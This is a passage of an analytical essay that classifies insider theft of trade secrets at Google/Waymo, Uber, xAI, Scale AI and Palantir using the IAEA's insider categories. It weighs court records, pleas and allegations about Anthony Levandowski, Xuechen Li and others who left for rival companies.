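| 1 to 26 | Circuit designs and other lidar hardware files from SVN, including one simulation of a laser circuit | 11 December 2015 |
| 27 and 28 | Presentations on a laser design and on a lidar engineering problem | 19 November and 18 December 2015 |
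| 29 to 32 | Instructions for calibrating, tuning and testing lidar | 4 January 2016 |
| 33 | A document tracking the whole project's goals and progress | 11 January 2016 |

Of the 33 files, 32 concerned hardware or how to set it up, and none was the source code that drives the car. The simulation was software, but it modelled a circuit. The tracking document set out goals for every team, so it probably touched on software too. The examples Waymo gave of its secrets in the civil case were also about hardware, such as the position and firing rate of the laser diodes. Levandowski may have kept software as well. Stroz found 734 source code files on his devices and in his accounts but could not tell whether they belonged to Google.

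Levandowski pleaded guilty only to count 33. He admitted that the tracking document was a trade secret, that he downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber, and that he opened it after resigning (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty To Theft*). The document contained quarterly goals, weekly metrics, summaries of technical problems and notes on how the team had solved earlier ones (Lidar News, *Anthony Levandowski Pleads Guilty in Google Case*). Stroz dated his last use of the document to 24 February 2016, two days after Otto and Uber signed a preliminary agreement.

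In the plea agreement, Levandowski also acknowledged downloading about 14,000 files and transferring them to his own laptop, as Waymo had described, but he did not plead guilty to stealing those files. He also did not concede that Otto or Uber built anything from the lidar designs. That claim was the core of Waymo's lawsuit and remains an allegation.

Judge William Alsup sentenced Levandowski in August 2020 to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution to Waymo, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail For Trade Secret*. Prosecutors had asked for 27 months and Levandowski for at most a year of home confinement, as Law360's *USA v. Levandowski* records. Alsup called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". He was probably describing more than the theft of one progress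 report, for which Levandowski accepted a loss estimate of up to $1.5 million. Prosecutors had also shown him evidence of the bulk download, and a judge may consider conduct beyond the admitted count at sentencing. His remark carries some weight as an experienced judge's view of the evidence, but it is not a verdict on the other 32 files.

Levandowski never served his sentence. The court had deferred it because of the pandemic, and President Trump gave him a full pardon in January 2021. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) praised his work and listed his supporters but did not dispute the facts he had admitted, so the pardon does not change the evidence for classifying him.

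### How Waymo found out

Nothing suggests that anyone at Google noticed the download when it happened. Waymo said the sudden resignations, Otto's launch in May 2016 and Uber's purchase of Otto in August made it suspicious. It investigated that summer and found the 14,000 files, as well as downloads by others who had left. If the purchase was one of the reasons, Waymo was still investigating eight months after the copying.

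On 13 December 2016, a company that made lidar components for Waymo copied a Waymo employee on an email titled "OTTO FILES", apparently by mistake. The address list suggested that the email was meant for the supplier's Uber team. The email included a drawing of a circuit board that, according to Waymo, bore a "striking resemblance" to its own current design. Waymo already knew that Levandowski had downloaded that design, but the email suggested that Otto and Uber were using it.

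In February 2017 Waymo sought confirmation through a public records request to Nevada officials for Otto's filings. It received one in which Otto described its lidar as "custom built", with 64 lasers. (The complaint dates the request to February 2016, but this must be a slip, since Otto made the filing after Uber bought the company.) Waymo called the filing the final piece of the puzzle, but it was weaker evidence than that, because Uber had previously used a lidar from the supplier Velodyne that also had 64 lasers. Otto's claim to have built its own lidar fitted Waymo's suspicion but did not prove where the design came from.

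Waymo sued on 23 February 2017, 440 days after the download and 72 days after the email. Google took longer to discover Ding's uploads, but Levandowski was about to leave, so he only had to avoid attention for a few weeks. If Google had searched his recent downloads when he resigned, it might have found the 14,000 files before Uber signed anything with him.

### A manager who took files in bulk

Levandowski was an active non-violent insider who committed an abrupt theft. He copied the files himself, with no sign of force. His access was authorised, as far as anyone has shown. He had to look up how to reach the server, which suggests he seldom used it, but neither Waymo nor the prosecutors accused him of breaking in or using someone else's password.

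Levandowski admitted in his plea that he knowingly stole the tracking document. His intent in taking the other files must be inferred from what he did. He told Stroz that he had kept work files on personal devices in the normal course of his job, which could explain much of the old material on his laptop. It explains far less well why he downloaded a server's worth of designs while planning a rival company, moved them to his own computer and then wiped the laptop he had used.

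The case is classed as "abrupt" because of those designs. Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files in one day and had them on his own computer within three more days. However, the document he admitted stealing, which led to his conviction, was one of at least 20 he took from Google Drive over about three months. That looks more like protracted theft on a small scale. "Abrupt" still describes the whole case better, because the Google Drive files were a tiny fraction of what he took.

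In principle, a bulk download should be easier to catch than Ding's method. Levandowski copied over a hundred times as many files in a day as Ding did on his first day of uploading, and he took them from a server he apparently had to learn to use. But Google never confronted him while he worked there, so his case doesn't show whether he would have stopped if confronted.

Because Levandowski led the lidar engineers, he could ask for access to lidar drawings without seeming odd, and he knew which documents mattered. The bulk download is poor evidence of that knowledge, since only about a fifth of the data concerned lidar and he seems to have taken whatever was there. He was more selective with the Google Drive files. He took the instructions for calibrating the finished sensor, which someone with only the circuit drawings would still have to work out. A rival could also learn from the tracking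 document which problems the team had already solved, and as a manager he was well placed to know its value.

Levandowski's seniority also put him in a position to persuade colleagues to leave with him, whereas a nuclear plant operator would probably worry about a manager using his authority to order somebody to open a door. While still at Google, he discussed his start-up one to one with more than 20 colleagues, sometimes in their regular update meetings with him. He told Stroz that by late March 2016, 16 of Otto's roughly 30 employees had come from Google. Recruiting them was not in itself a theft of secrets, even if it broke his own obligations to Google.

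### Was Uber a colluding outsider?

Uber colluded in the copying only if it was involved before Levandowski left Google in January 2016. Knowingly accepting the secrets later could still count as colluding in their use at Otto and Uber.

Levandowski told Stroz that he began meeting Uber executives in June 2015. He asked one of them how much Uber would pay for Google's self-driving team, supposedly to learn the team's market value. Between September and December, the talks moved from selling Uber car kits to selling it his company. Prosecutors said the negotiations intensified in December and January, when he copied the files.

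The timing is suggestive, and so is a September 2015 note on his phone that mentioned doing business for Uber and included the question "how can it not have Google IP in it". But the note could equally mean he was worried about keeping Google's intellectual property out. Nothing in Stroz's findings shows that Uber asked him to copy anything. The surviving messages are too incomplete to rule it out, because one of his iPhones had none from before 6 February 2016, and he and his colleagues had been deleting their texts.

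On 22 February 2016 Uber and Otto signed a term sheet, a preliminary agreement on how Uber might buy Otto. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re* (2017) describes an unusual protection in it. If the parties went on to sign a purchase agreement, Uber would cover Levandowski and certain colleagues against claims by their former employer over any "Bad Act", which expressly included taking that employer's trade secrets. For anything done before that signing, the protection applied only if they had disclosed it truthfully to Stroz.

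Waymo could reasonably see the indemnity as a promise to protect a thief. A more innocent explanation is that Uber wanted to find out what it was buying and offered the protection to make people talk. It was free to walk away after hearing the answers. In either case, Uber plainly foresaw that Levandowski might have taken secrets. But it made the promise after he had left Google, so the indemnity is weak evidence that Uber had anything to do with the copying.

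On 11 March 2016 Levandowski told Uber's executives about the five disks. According to Levandowski, one of them, Cameron Poetzscher, instructed him to preserve the disks, while Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Lior Ron, who started Otto with Levandowski, remembered Kalanick saying that he did not want the data at Uber or to know what happened to the disks. Another executive later phoned to say that they should not destroy the disks, but Levandowski said he already had.

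In early April Stroz gave Uber's lawyers redacted notes of its interviews and data on what it found on the devices. The purchase agreement, dated 11 April, did not allow Uber to back out because of earlier Bad Acts. So Uber committed to the deal a month after its executives had heard that Levandowski still had Google's confidential files. In a later ruling, *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, the same court found that he made his disclosures so that Uber could decide whether to buy Otto and, if it did, to create a record for settling the indemnity.

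Waymo had to fight for the Stroz report because Uber and Levandowski both argued that it was legally privileged. Levandowski took his claim to the Federal Circuit appeals court, which rejected it in September 2017 (Justia, *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, 2017). When the report came out, Waymo said that Uber had bought Levandowski's company "knowing all of this", in a statement published in Axios' *The due diligence report at center of Waymo-Uber case* (2017). "All" seems too strong, because Stroz did not finish its report until August, when Uber was already committed. Waymo also mentioned thousands of covert photographs of computer screens, but Stroz described the relevant pictures on Levandowski's devices as mostly showing car parts and whiteboards.

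The same report is also Uber's best evidence, because Stroz found nothing indicating that Levandowski had passed Google's data to Otto or anyone else. Uber said that Waymo had spent 60 hours inspecting its buildings, source code, documents and computers without finding any Google material, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public*. Uber had fired Levandowski earlier that year. Shortly before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2018) noted that Otto Trucking, a sister company that Waymo had also sued, had won its part of the case without a trial. The 2019 indictment charged only Levandowski.

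None of this is conclusive. Stroz did not read every relevant document and could not examine disks that no longer existed. An inspection for copied files would also miss a design that somebody had studied and redrawn. But Otto's lidar had another possible source. Levandowski had secretly helped set up a lidar company in 2012, later called Tyto, which Otto bought in 2016. If some of Otto's technology came from Tyto, Uber could have acquired a custom lidar without using the 14,000 files. That would help Uber, but it would do little for Levandowski's reputation, since prosecutors said he had hidden the company from Google.

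Uber settled by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million at the time and promising not to use the technology taken from Google, according to Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski*. A settlement is often the least useful evidence in a case like this, and this one can support either side. The payment was more than a third of Otto's reported price, which suggests Waymo's claim had some merit. But Uber may have paid to avoid the risk of losing, and its promise doesn't show that it had used the technology.

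| Reading of Uber's role | What it would require | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It colluded in the copying | A request, plan or encouragement before Levandowski left Google | Talks at the right time, but no known request |
| It colluded in using the secrets | Uber staff knowingly receiving or using Waymo's designs | A similar circuit board, according to Waymo; Uber denied it, and Stroz found no transfer |
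| It hired and protected him but did not use the files | Knowledge that he had kept material, and measures to keep it out of Uber | Knowledge is well supported; whether the measures worked is disputed |

The last reading fits the evidence best. Uber knew enough to be worried, and it went ahead with Levandowski even though he had told the company that he possessed a competitor's confidential files. This looks reckless, and it may have helped him profit from leaving Google, but it does not prove that Uber cooperated in stealing or using the files. His guilty plea does not prove it either. He admitted that he meant the tracking document to benefit Uber, but that does not establish that Uber knew about it. Courts later faced a related question about OpenAI as a hiring company.

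Evidence of a request from Uber would not change Levandowski's category, but it would matter to companies planning their defences. An insider in contact with a rival can find out what the rival lacks and look for it, rather than relying on his own judgement of what is valuable.

### The others who left for Otto

Waymo accused two more former employees of taking files but did not name or sue them. One was a supply chain manager who joined Otto in July 2016. About a month before resigning, he allegedly downloaded confidential information on suppliers and manufacturing. The other was a hardware engineer who allegedly downloaded three files of research on possible suppliers the day he resigned, also in July 2016. Waymo believed he had gone to Otto too. In *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber*, a statement published the day it sued, Waymo (2017) called these downloads and Levandowski's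 part of a "concerted plan".

If the allegations are true, both men were active non-violent insiders, but this would not establish that insiders colluded, since people can take files to the same new employer without having agreed to do so. Levandowski had left Google by the time of these downloads, so any plan between him and the two men would have been collusion between insiders and an outsider. Collusion between insiders that summer would have required the two men to plan together, and Waymo offered no message or meeting as evidence that they did.

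Its best evidence of coordination was that Otto contacted one of Waymo's suppliers at about the same time and tried to order similar lidar parts. The relationship was secret, so somebody had probably told Otto about it. But the supply chain manager had spent months vetting the supplier and would hardly have needed a file to remember its name. If he only passed on the name, he was supplying information, which is closer to what a passive insider does.

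There is better evidence of cooperation between Levandowski and Ron, who both worked at Google while they planned their company. In January 2016 someone used Ron's computer to search for ways to delete files securely, and in March Levandowski told Ron to delete all his messages that night. Stroz concluded, however, that Ron had kept very little of Google's confidential information, and thought many of his deletions could have been honest attempts to get rid of that information. The two men were certainly preparing to compete with their employer, but their cooperation would count as insider collusion in the theft only if it extended to the copying of the files. Nothing Stroz reported shows that Ron knew about the download when Levandowski made it.

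## Staff accused of taking files to a rival AI company: the lawsuits of 2025

Waymo neither named nor sued the two other former employees it accused of taking files, so they never had to answer in court. Most of the people accused in the AI lawsuits of 2025 are in a similar position. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, did sue one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. A month later it sued OpenAI over eight former employees, including Li, but did not name any of them as defendants. Scale AI and Palantir filed similar suits around the same time.

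The evidence is mostly complaints, replies and preliminary rulings, so any classification has to be conditional. For each person, one can ask which insider type would fit if the allegation were true, and what innocent explanation would mean that none fits.

### Xuechen Li and the xAI code

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he helped develop and train Grok and had access to components from every part of the company's technology. He signed an agreement to keep xAI's information confidential and to return or delete any copies when he left.

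In the summer of 2025 xAI helped Li sell about $7 million of his shares. He received more than $4.7 million on 23 July and another $2.2 million on 25 July. xAI alleged that he also copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July. He resigned three days later.

xAI presented the sales as the prelude to a betrayal. They would fit someone who was planning to leave, but they are weak evidence of theft. The company arranged both transactions itself, and people who work for private companies don't get many chances to turn shares into cash.

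The August complaint vaguely describes what Li took as "cutting-edge AI technologies" better than those in ChatGPT. *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) reports a more specific claim from the later suit against OpenAI, that Li uploaded xAI's entire source code base to a personal cloud account. Source code includes the programs that train and run a model. A rival could learn a great deal from it, but would still need the weights to run Grok.

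Li allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them all. xAI said it relied on this certificate and let him leave without investigating further. Google had closed its first investigation of Linwei Ding after he signed a similar statement.

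xAI discovered the upload on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its data loss prevention software. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, compared with 587 days for Ding's first uploads, and xAI did not need a tip from outside. However, the software was supposed to prevent such transfers as well as record them, and Li had already left. If xAI had reviewed his recent activity when he resigned, it might have found the upload while he still worked there.

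It is also unclear whether Li had already accepted a new job when he copied the files. xAI said that he accepted an offer from OpenAI before he resigned on 28 July. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, OpenAI says it made the offer on 28 July and he accepted by 1 August. If OpenAI is right, Li copied the files three days before he had an offer, although he was already in touch with one of its recruiters.

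### What Li reportedly admitted

xAI emailed Li on the day it found the upload and demanded the files back. He met its lawyers on 14 and 15 August, bringing a criminal defence lawyer. According to xAI, he admitted that he had taken the files intentionally and tried to hide it, and he handed over a handwritten statement to that effect.

Li's reported admission is the most important evidence against him, but it isn't equivalent to a guilty plea. Anthony Levandowski admitted his theft to a judge, in a document anyone can read. xAI paraphrased what Li said in the meetings rather than quoting him. It said he had admitted to having "misappropriated" trade secrets, which is a legal conclusion that an engineer might not have put in those words. Li could truthfully have admitted taking files without conceding that they were trade secrets.

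On 18 August Li authorised xAI's experts to copy and search his devices and accounts. xAI then complained that he had left out the password for the most important account, which he had changed on 11 August after receiving the demand. It also said it had found accounts he had not disclosed. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts.

If that account is accurate, Li confessed but still denied xAI access to where he had stored its files. By the IAEA's standard, identifying Li should have neutralised him, but xAI was still trying to recover the files when it sued him on 28 August. The episode provides little evidence about whether an insider stops stealing when confronted, because Li had already left xAI and no longer had access.

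### The restraining order and the FBI

Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to give up his existing devices and accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. It also required him to list everywhere he had stored that information and barred him from using, sharing or destroying it.

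It also barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with a competitor's employees or customers, until xAI, his former employer, confirmed that he no longer had any of its information. For someone with his expertise, this came close to a ban on working. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and he never worked there.

Lin found that the evidence met the requirements for a temporary order. That gives the allegations only slightly more support than a complaint alone would. Judges decide such requests quickly, before either side has had to produce most of its evidence, and Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that Lin would issue some kind of order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

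There was also a criminal investigation. According to Li's court filings, as summarised by Beck Reed Riden, FBI agents searched his home, car, hotel room and person the day before xAI sued. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive. The searches matter as evidence because a judge must find probable cause before issuing a warrant. But probable cause is a much lower standard than proof, and the FBI may have relied partly on information from xAI.

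Li's main defence has been the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. His lawyers argued that listing his devices and accounts would in effect be admitting that he had possessed and moved the data. On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning under oath but could refuse to answer particular questions. In a civil case, unlike a criminal one, xAI can ask the court to draw conclusions from his silence. Those conclusions should carry little weight in classifying him, because a competent lawyer would probably advise even an innocent client under FBI investigation to say nothing.

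The suit against Li was still under way in February 2026, when Belanger also described the criminal investigation as unresolved. Until either produces a finding or a plea, the case against Li consists of xAI's description of logs, its report that he made an admission, and a temporary court order.

### Which category would fit Li

If xAI's account is true, Li was an active non-violent insider who committed an abrupt theft. His job gave him authorised access. He copied the files himself, and the renaming and deleted logs suggest he knew he was not allowed to. All the copying alleged in the complaint took place on one day, shortly before he left, which resembles Levandowski's bulk download.

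To fall outside every category, Li would have to show that he didn't copy the files, had permission to copy them, or copied them by accident. An automatic backup might copy a code base without anyone intending it, but it would not normally hide evidence of the copying. Wanting a record of his own work would be a more sympathetic motive than helping a competitor, but it wouldn't change the category.

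His category also does not depend on xAI's claim against OpenAI. Lin dismissed that claim for the second and apparently last time in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

### The other seven from xAI

xAI named or described seven more former employees in its suit against OpenAI, and what it alleged about them ranges from copying source code to changing jobs. The table follows the accounts of the February 2026 ruling by Belanger and in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). The last column assumes that each allegation is true.

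| Person | Allegation | Reply or possible innocent explanation | Category if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code and a recording of a staff meeting with Musk to a personal device | He says he deleted the material before starting at OpenAI | Active non-violent, if he knew he lacked permission |
| Two former employees | Kept work chats on personal devices and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party | xAI had staff use personal devices for work messages, according to OpenAI | None for keeping the chats; unclear for sharing them |
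| One former employee | Tried and failed to open an xAI document on data centres after joining OpenAI | Could have followed an old link | None, because authorised access had ended |
| A senior finance executive | Knew about xAI's data centres and took a job at OpenAI | OpenAI says he did not contact it until weeks after leaving xAI | None |
| Two former employees | Left xAI for OpenAI | Nothing to answer | None |

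Of the seven, only Fraiture clearly resembles an insider adversary. Beck Reed Riden report the allegation that he used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing system for nearby devices, to copy code for xAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI (2025), in its formal answer to the suit, pointed out that even by xAI's account he deleted the code while he still worked at xAI.

Deleting the files would not undo an unauthorised copy, so Fraiture would still belong in the active category. It does make an innocent explanation more believable, because an engineer who copied code to work on his own laptop might delete it before leaving, whereas someone who meant to use it at OpenAI would have had good reason to keep it. Fraiture might also have intended to take the code and then changed his mind. If so, he gave it up before anyone confronted him, which the IAEA's assumption about frightened insiders does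 not cover.

The two people with the work chats are harder to classify. OpenAI said that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps for work, and in some cases kept sending information to their phones after they had left the company and tried to leave the channels. If so, the two had the chats because of xAI's own practices. But according to the ruling, they admitted passing on some of the information. That could make them passive insiders, but nobody has publicly identified the recipient, who could have been a competitor, a journalist or a lawyer. The two had also apparently left xAI by then, so strictly speaking they were no longer insiders.

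The failed attempt to open a document raises the same timing problem. A former employee who tries to get back into a company's files is an outsider, even if they know from their old job where to look. Such an attempt could be an attack or just a click on an old bookmark, and a single failure doesn't show which.

xAI's case against the finance executive rested largely on what he knew. He had worked there for three months and, when xAI wrote to him about confidentiality, he replied with an obscenity. Lin did not accept his hostility as evidence that he had used its secrets. OpenAI said that he had left because he refused to take part in unlawful activity at xAI, and that he had filed an arbitration claim about it. That is an untested allegation as well, this time against xAI. Neither side's version includes him copying a file.

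### Scale AI and Palantir

Scale AI's September 2025 lawsuit concerned customers more than technology. Scale, which supplies AI developers with training data, sued its competitor Mercor and a former manager who had gone to work there. Scale accused him of taking more than 100 confidential documents, including material on its strategy for particular customers, and of promoting Mercor to one of Scale's largest customers before he left.

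He replied publicly that he had some old files in a personal drive, had not used them in his new job and had meant no harm. Mercor said that it had never looked at the files and had offered to have him destroy them. He was an active non-violent insider if Scale is right that he gathered the documents to help Mercor, but he fits none of the categories if his own account is right. Promoting a competitor to a customer while still employed would be disloyal in either case, but it does not show why he had the files.

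Palantir, which sells data analysis software, sued former engineers in New York in October 2025 after they joined Percepta, a start-up that helps businesses adopt AI. Palantir alleged that one engineer sent herself confidential documents around the time she resigned. If she did so knowing that she had no right to them, she was an active non-violent insider, but she would be in none of the categories if she needed them to finish or hand over her work. Much of the case concerned promises not to compete with Palantir or recruit from it. Breaking such a promise is not an insider act in the IAEA's sense, since a person can do it without misusing any access.

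Without that allegation, the Palantir engineers would look much like the two people who simply left xAI. They had valuable knowledge and took jobs where it was useful, as most experienced employees do when they change companies.

### Files kept by oversight, or never used

People accused of taking files often say both that they kept them by mistake and that they never used them. Only the first defence affects which insider type a case falls under, though the two are easy to confuse.

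An insider adversary must act with awareness and intent. Someone who saves documents to a home computer for weekend work and forgets them when changing jobs may have broken a contract, but has not knowingly acted against the employer. This person is not an unwitting insider either, unless an adversary exploits the files. Many people probably still have a former employer's documents, and counting them all as adversaries would make the category useless.

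Not using the files is a weaker defence, because knowingly taking them without permission is enough to make someone an active insider. Smirnov had no buyer for his uranium, and prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had sent Google's secrets to anyone, but both were active insiders.

Whether the secrets were used matters more in a civil suit, particularly against a new employer. Lin wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," Courthouse News Service reported. But the federal statute also covers acquiring a secret by improper means, so an employee may be liable for taking a secret even without using it. Lin accepted that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She did not decide whether those claims were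 true.

An engineer might also leave with forgotten files, discover them a month later and decide to keep them. That decision is deliberate, but by then the engineer is an outsider. The IAEA's scheme has no good category for this person, presumably because nuclear workers rarely take uranium home by accident.

Intent therefore has to be inferred from what the person did. Copying a large amount of material just before resigning is more suspicious than having years of it in an old account, and renaming files or deleting logs is more suspicious still. Offering to delete the files when asked doesn't settle the question by itself, because a guilty person who has been caught might make the same offer as someone who made an honest mistake.

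Exit certificates help less than companies might hope. An employee who has stated in writing that he or she searched for the files will find it harder to claim later to have forgotten about them. But people in a hurry sign forms without doing what the forms require, so a false certificate could come from a thief or from someone who didn't bother to look.

### Why these suits are weaker evidence than the criminal cases

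A company that files a civil complaint does not have to prove its allegations at that stage, unlike the prosecutors at Ding's trial. It can make some of them "on information and belief", meaning it believes they are true but has no direct knowledge of them.

An OpenAI recruiter sent Li a link on 24 July, the day before the alleged copying. xAI said on information and belief that the link led to a cloud storage location, without saying what was stored there, which misleadingly suggested that she might have given him somewhere to put stolen code. OpenAI published the messages and said that the link led to a recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload anything to it.

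Other allegations seem to have gone further than the facts. Beck Reed Riden says xAI claimed in an amended complaint that Li had opened his accounts from OpenAI's network and that OpenAI had learned of this during his onboarding. But Li never worked at OpenAI, so either the complaint or the firm's summary of it is probably wrong. The firm also reports a claim that the finance executive took a confidential expansion plan to OpenAI, but Lin found that xAI had alleged only that the executive possessed secrets about data centres.

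When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge generally assumes that its factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. The ruling may therefore describe someone's conduct without finding that it happened. Press reports can obscure the distinction between allegations and findings. Belanger writes that two employees "admitted to stealing confidential information", which is stronger than saying that xAI alleged they had. Fraiture has reportedly said that he deleted files he had improperly downloaded, which isn't necessarily a confession to theft.

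Companies also have a commercial reason to sue people who leave. OpenAI accused xAI of trying to "bully and threaten" former employees and discourage others from following them. OpenAI has an interest in that explanation because it wants to keep hiring from competitors, but some of xAI's choices support it. xAI named people whom it accused of nothing except changing jobs, and in its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the complaint or, alternatively, strike allegations from it. OpenAI also said that its lawyers had repeatedly asked before the suit which information was missing so that they could look for it, and that xAI had not replied.

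After losing its case against OpenAI in February 2026, xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused and said xAI should have investigated enough before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The case against Li looks better founded, because xAI described specific logs and a written admission, and the FBI had obtained warrants to search his property, though xAI may also have had an interest in frightening the rest of its staff.

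Civil cases are more likely than criminal ones to end without anyone establishing what happened. A company may settle because it has recovered its files, and an employee because the legal costs would be ruinous. In either case, the settlement doesn't show whether the employee meant to steal.

Li is the only person accused in these suits whose classification as an "active non-violent insider" has reasonably strong support. Fraiture might also fit this category if he knew he had no right to copy the code. Most of the others from xAI would be classified as "none" even if every allegation were true.

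## Passing on information without taking files: the passive insider

Smirnov, Ding and Levandowski were active insiders because they took something themselves, as Li and Fraiture allegedly did. A passive insider only supplies information for someone else's malicious act. An engineer could do a lot of damage this way, because the main ideas behind a model can reach a competitor without anyone copying a file. But the definition is hard to apply to AI companies, and none of the AI cases includes a proven example.

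### When the information is the target

In a nuclear theft, information only helps the thieves get the material. A guard who tells a gang when the patrol passes the vault is a passive insider because someone else still has to take the uranium.

Suppose instead that an engineer has dinner with a friend from a rival AI company and explains how her employer trains its model, including which methods failed. She looks passive because she only supplied information. But by sharing it she also carried out the theft, and insiders who carry out the malicious act are active.

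Some disclosures at an AI company don't have this problem. If she had described how her employer protects its model weights, and hackers had used her description to steal them, she would be in the same position as the guard.

One way to repair the definition is to ask how the insider got the information out. Under this stealth test, she is active if she used stealth or deceit, such as secretly copying files or inventing a reason to see them, and passive if she only repeated what she already knew. The test stays close to the IAEA's wording, which mentions stealth and deceit only for active insiders. However, hardly anyone who tips off a competitor tells their employer, so if keeping quiet counted as stealth, almost every passive insider would become active. The test therefore works only if it is limited to stealth in obtaining or moving the information.

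The alternative is a further-act test, under which an insider is passive if somebody still has to commit a malicious act after the disclosure. The engineer is then passive if hackers still have to break in and active if her friend's company already has what it wants. This test preserves the IAEA's distinction between means and ends, and it counts a completed theft as a theft. But it makes her category depend on what other people do next, which she may not know. It also requires deciding whether the rival's use of her employer's method is itself a malicious act. If it is, almost every disclosure has a malicious act still to come, and the engineer is passive in both cases.

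### What Li told OpenAI

xAI's suit against OpenAI is the nearest thing to a court test of this question, because by the end it depended on what Li had said in a presentation and not on the files he allegedly copied. It began in September 2025 as a broad complaint about eight departures. Judge Rita Lin gave her provisional view in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that lets companies sue over stolen secrets, xAI had to show that OpenAI had improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, or had induced someone else to. Lin saw no facts that suggested either. xAI had pointed out that an OpenAI recruiter replied "nw!" to Li at around the time of one of his downloads, but it could not say what she was replying to.

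Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight people who left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She also rejected the argument that OpenAI, as their employer, was responsible for its recruits' thefts. For OpenAI to be responsible, somebody would have had to use the secrets there, and Li never worked at OpenAI. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* points out that xAI itself obtained the order that kept Li out of OpenAI, which weakened its case that OpenAI benefited from him.

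xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave to OpenAI's engineers during his recruitment, while he still worked at xAI. He had been a senior engineer on Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025. He worked on post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text, and especially on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. xAI said that OpenAI was "lagging" in these areas and, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), that OpenAI knew its next update to ChatGPT could not compete on complex reasoning. OpenAI typically asks candidates to present a past project, and xAI argued that asking Li to do so amounted to asking him for xAI's techniques.

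Lin dismissed the suit again on 15 June, this time without leave to amend. Her main reason was that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring. If such questions counted as encouraging theft, she wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". xAI alleged that OpenAI had asked about "technical aspects" of a project, but offered no facts to suggest that OpenAI had asked for proprietary methods or that Li could not have discussed the project without revealing secrets.

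xAI's best evidence was Li's slide deck. By its account, the slides covered Grok's training recipes, which of them had worked best, and problems that xAI had found along the way, and the first page bore the words "confidential material". But xAI did not file the slides with its complaint, so Lin could not tell how detailed they were. Nor did it allege that Li had displayed them, and he might have used them only as notes. If the interviewers did see the label, they could have thought it referred to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential. And a company can have confidential information that is not a trade secret. Lin contrasted the slides with an earlier case in which a company allegedly received a report with Genentech's name on the cover, marked "Internal Only", and an instruction not to show it to others.

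Lin was perhaps generous to OpenAI here. If the slides listed a competitor's successful recipes, specialists in post-training would probably realise that the competitor wanted to keep the list secret. But xAI had the slides and did not show the court that they contained such a list. It also had no evidence comparable to Uber's written promise to protect Levandowski, which at least proved that Uber had foreseen a problem.

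Lin added that OpenAI would not have been liable even if it had known what it was hearing, because xAI alleged only "passive receipt" and acquiring a secret requires active conduct. (Lin's "passive" describes the listener, whereas the IAEA's describes the insider who talks, even if the listener is very active.) This part of the ruling may be open to challenge because the Ninth Circuit, in a case under Idaho law, had relied on a dictionary that defined acquiring as coming "into possession, control, or power of disposal" of something, though Lin thought this was compatible with her distinction between passive receipt and active conduct. xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

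### What the rulings leave open about Li

Lin had to decide only whether xAI had a case against OpenAI, so she did not decide whether Li revealed secrets in the presentation. In the separate suit against him, Li had invoked the Fifth Amendment when asked whether he had shared any secrets with OpenAI. Lin said that even if his silence implied that he had, it was not evidence of what OpenAI knew.

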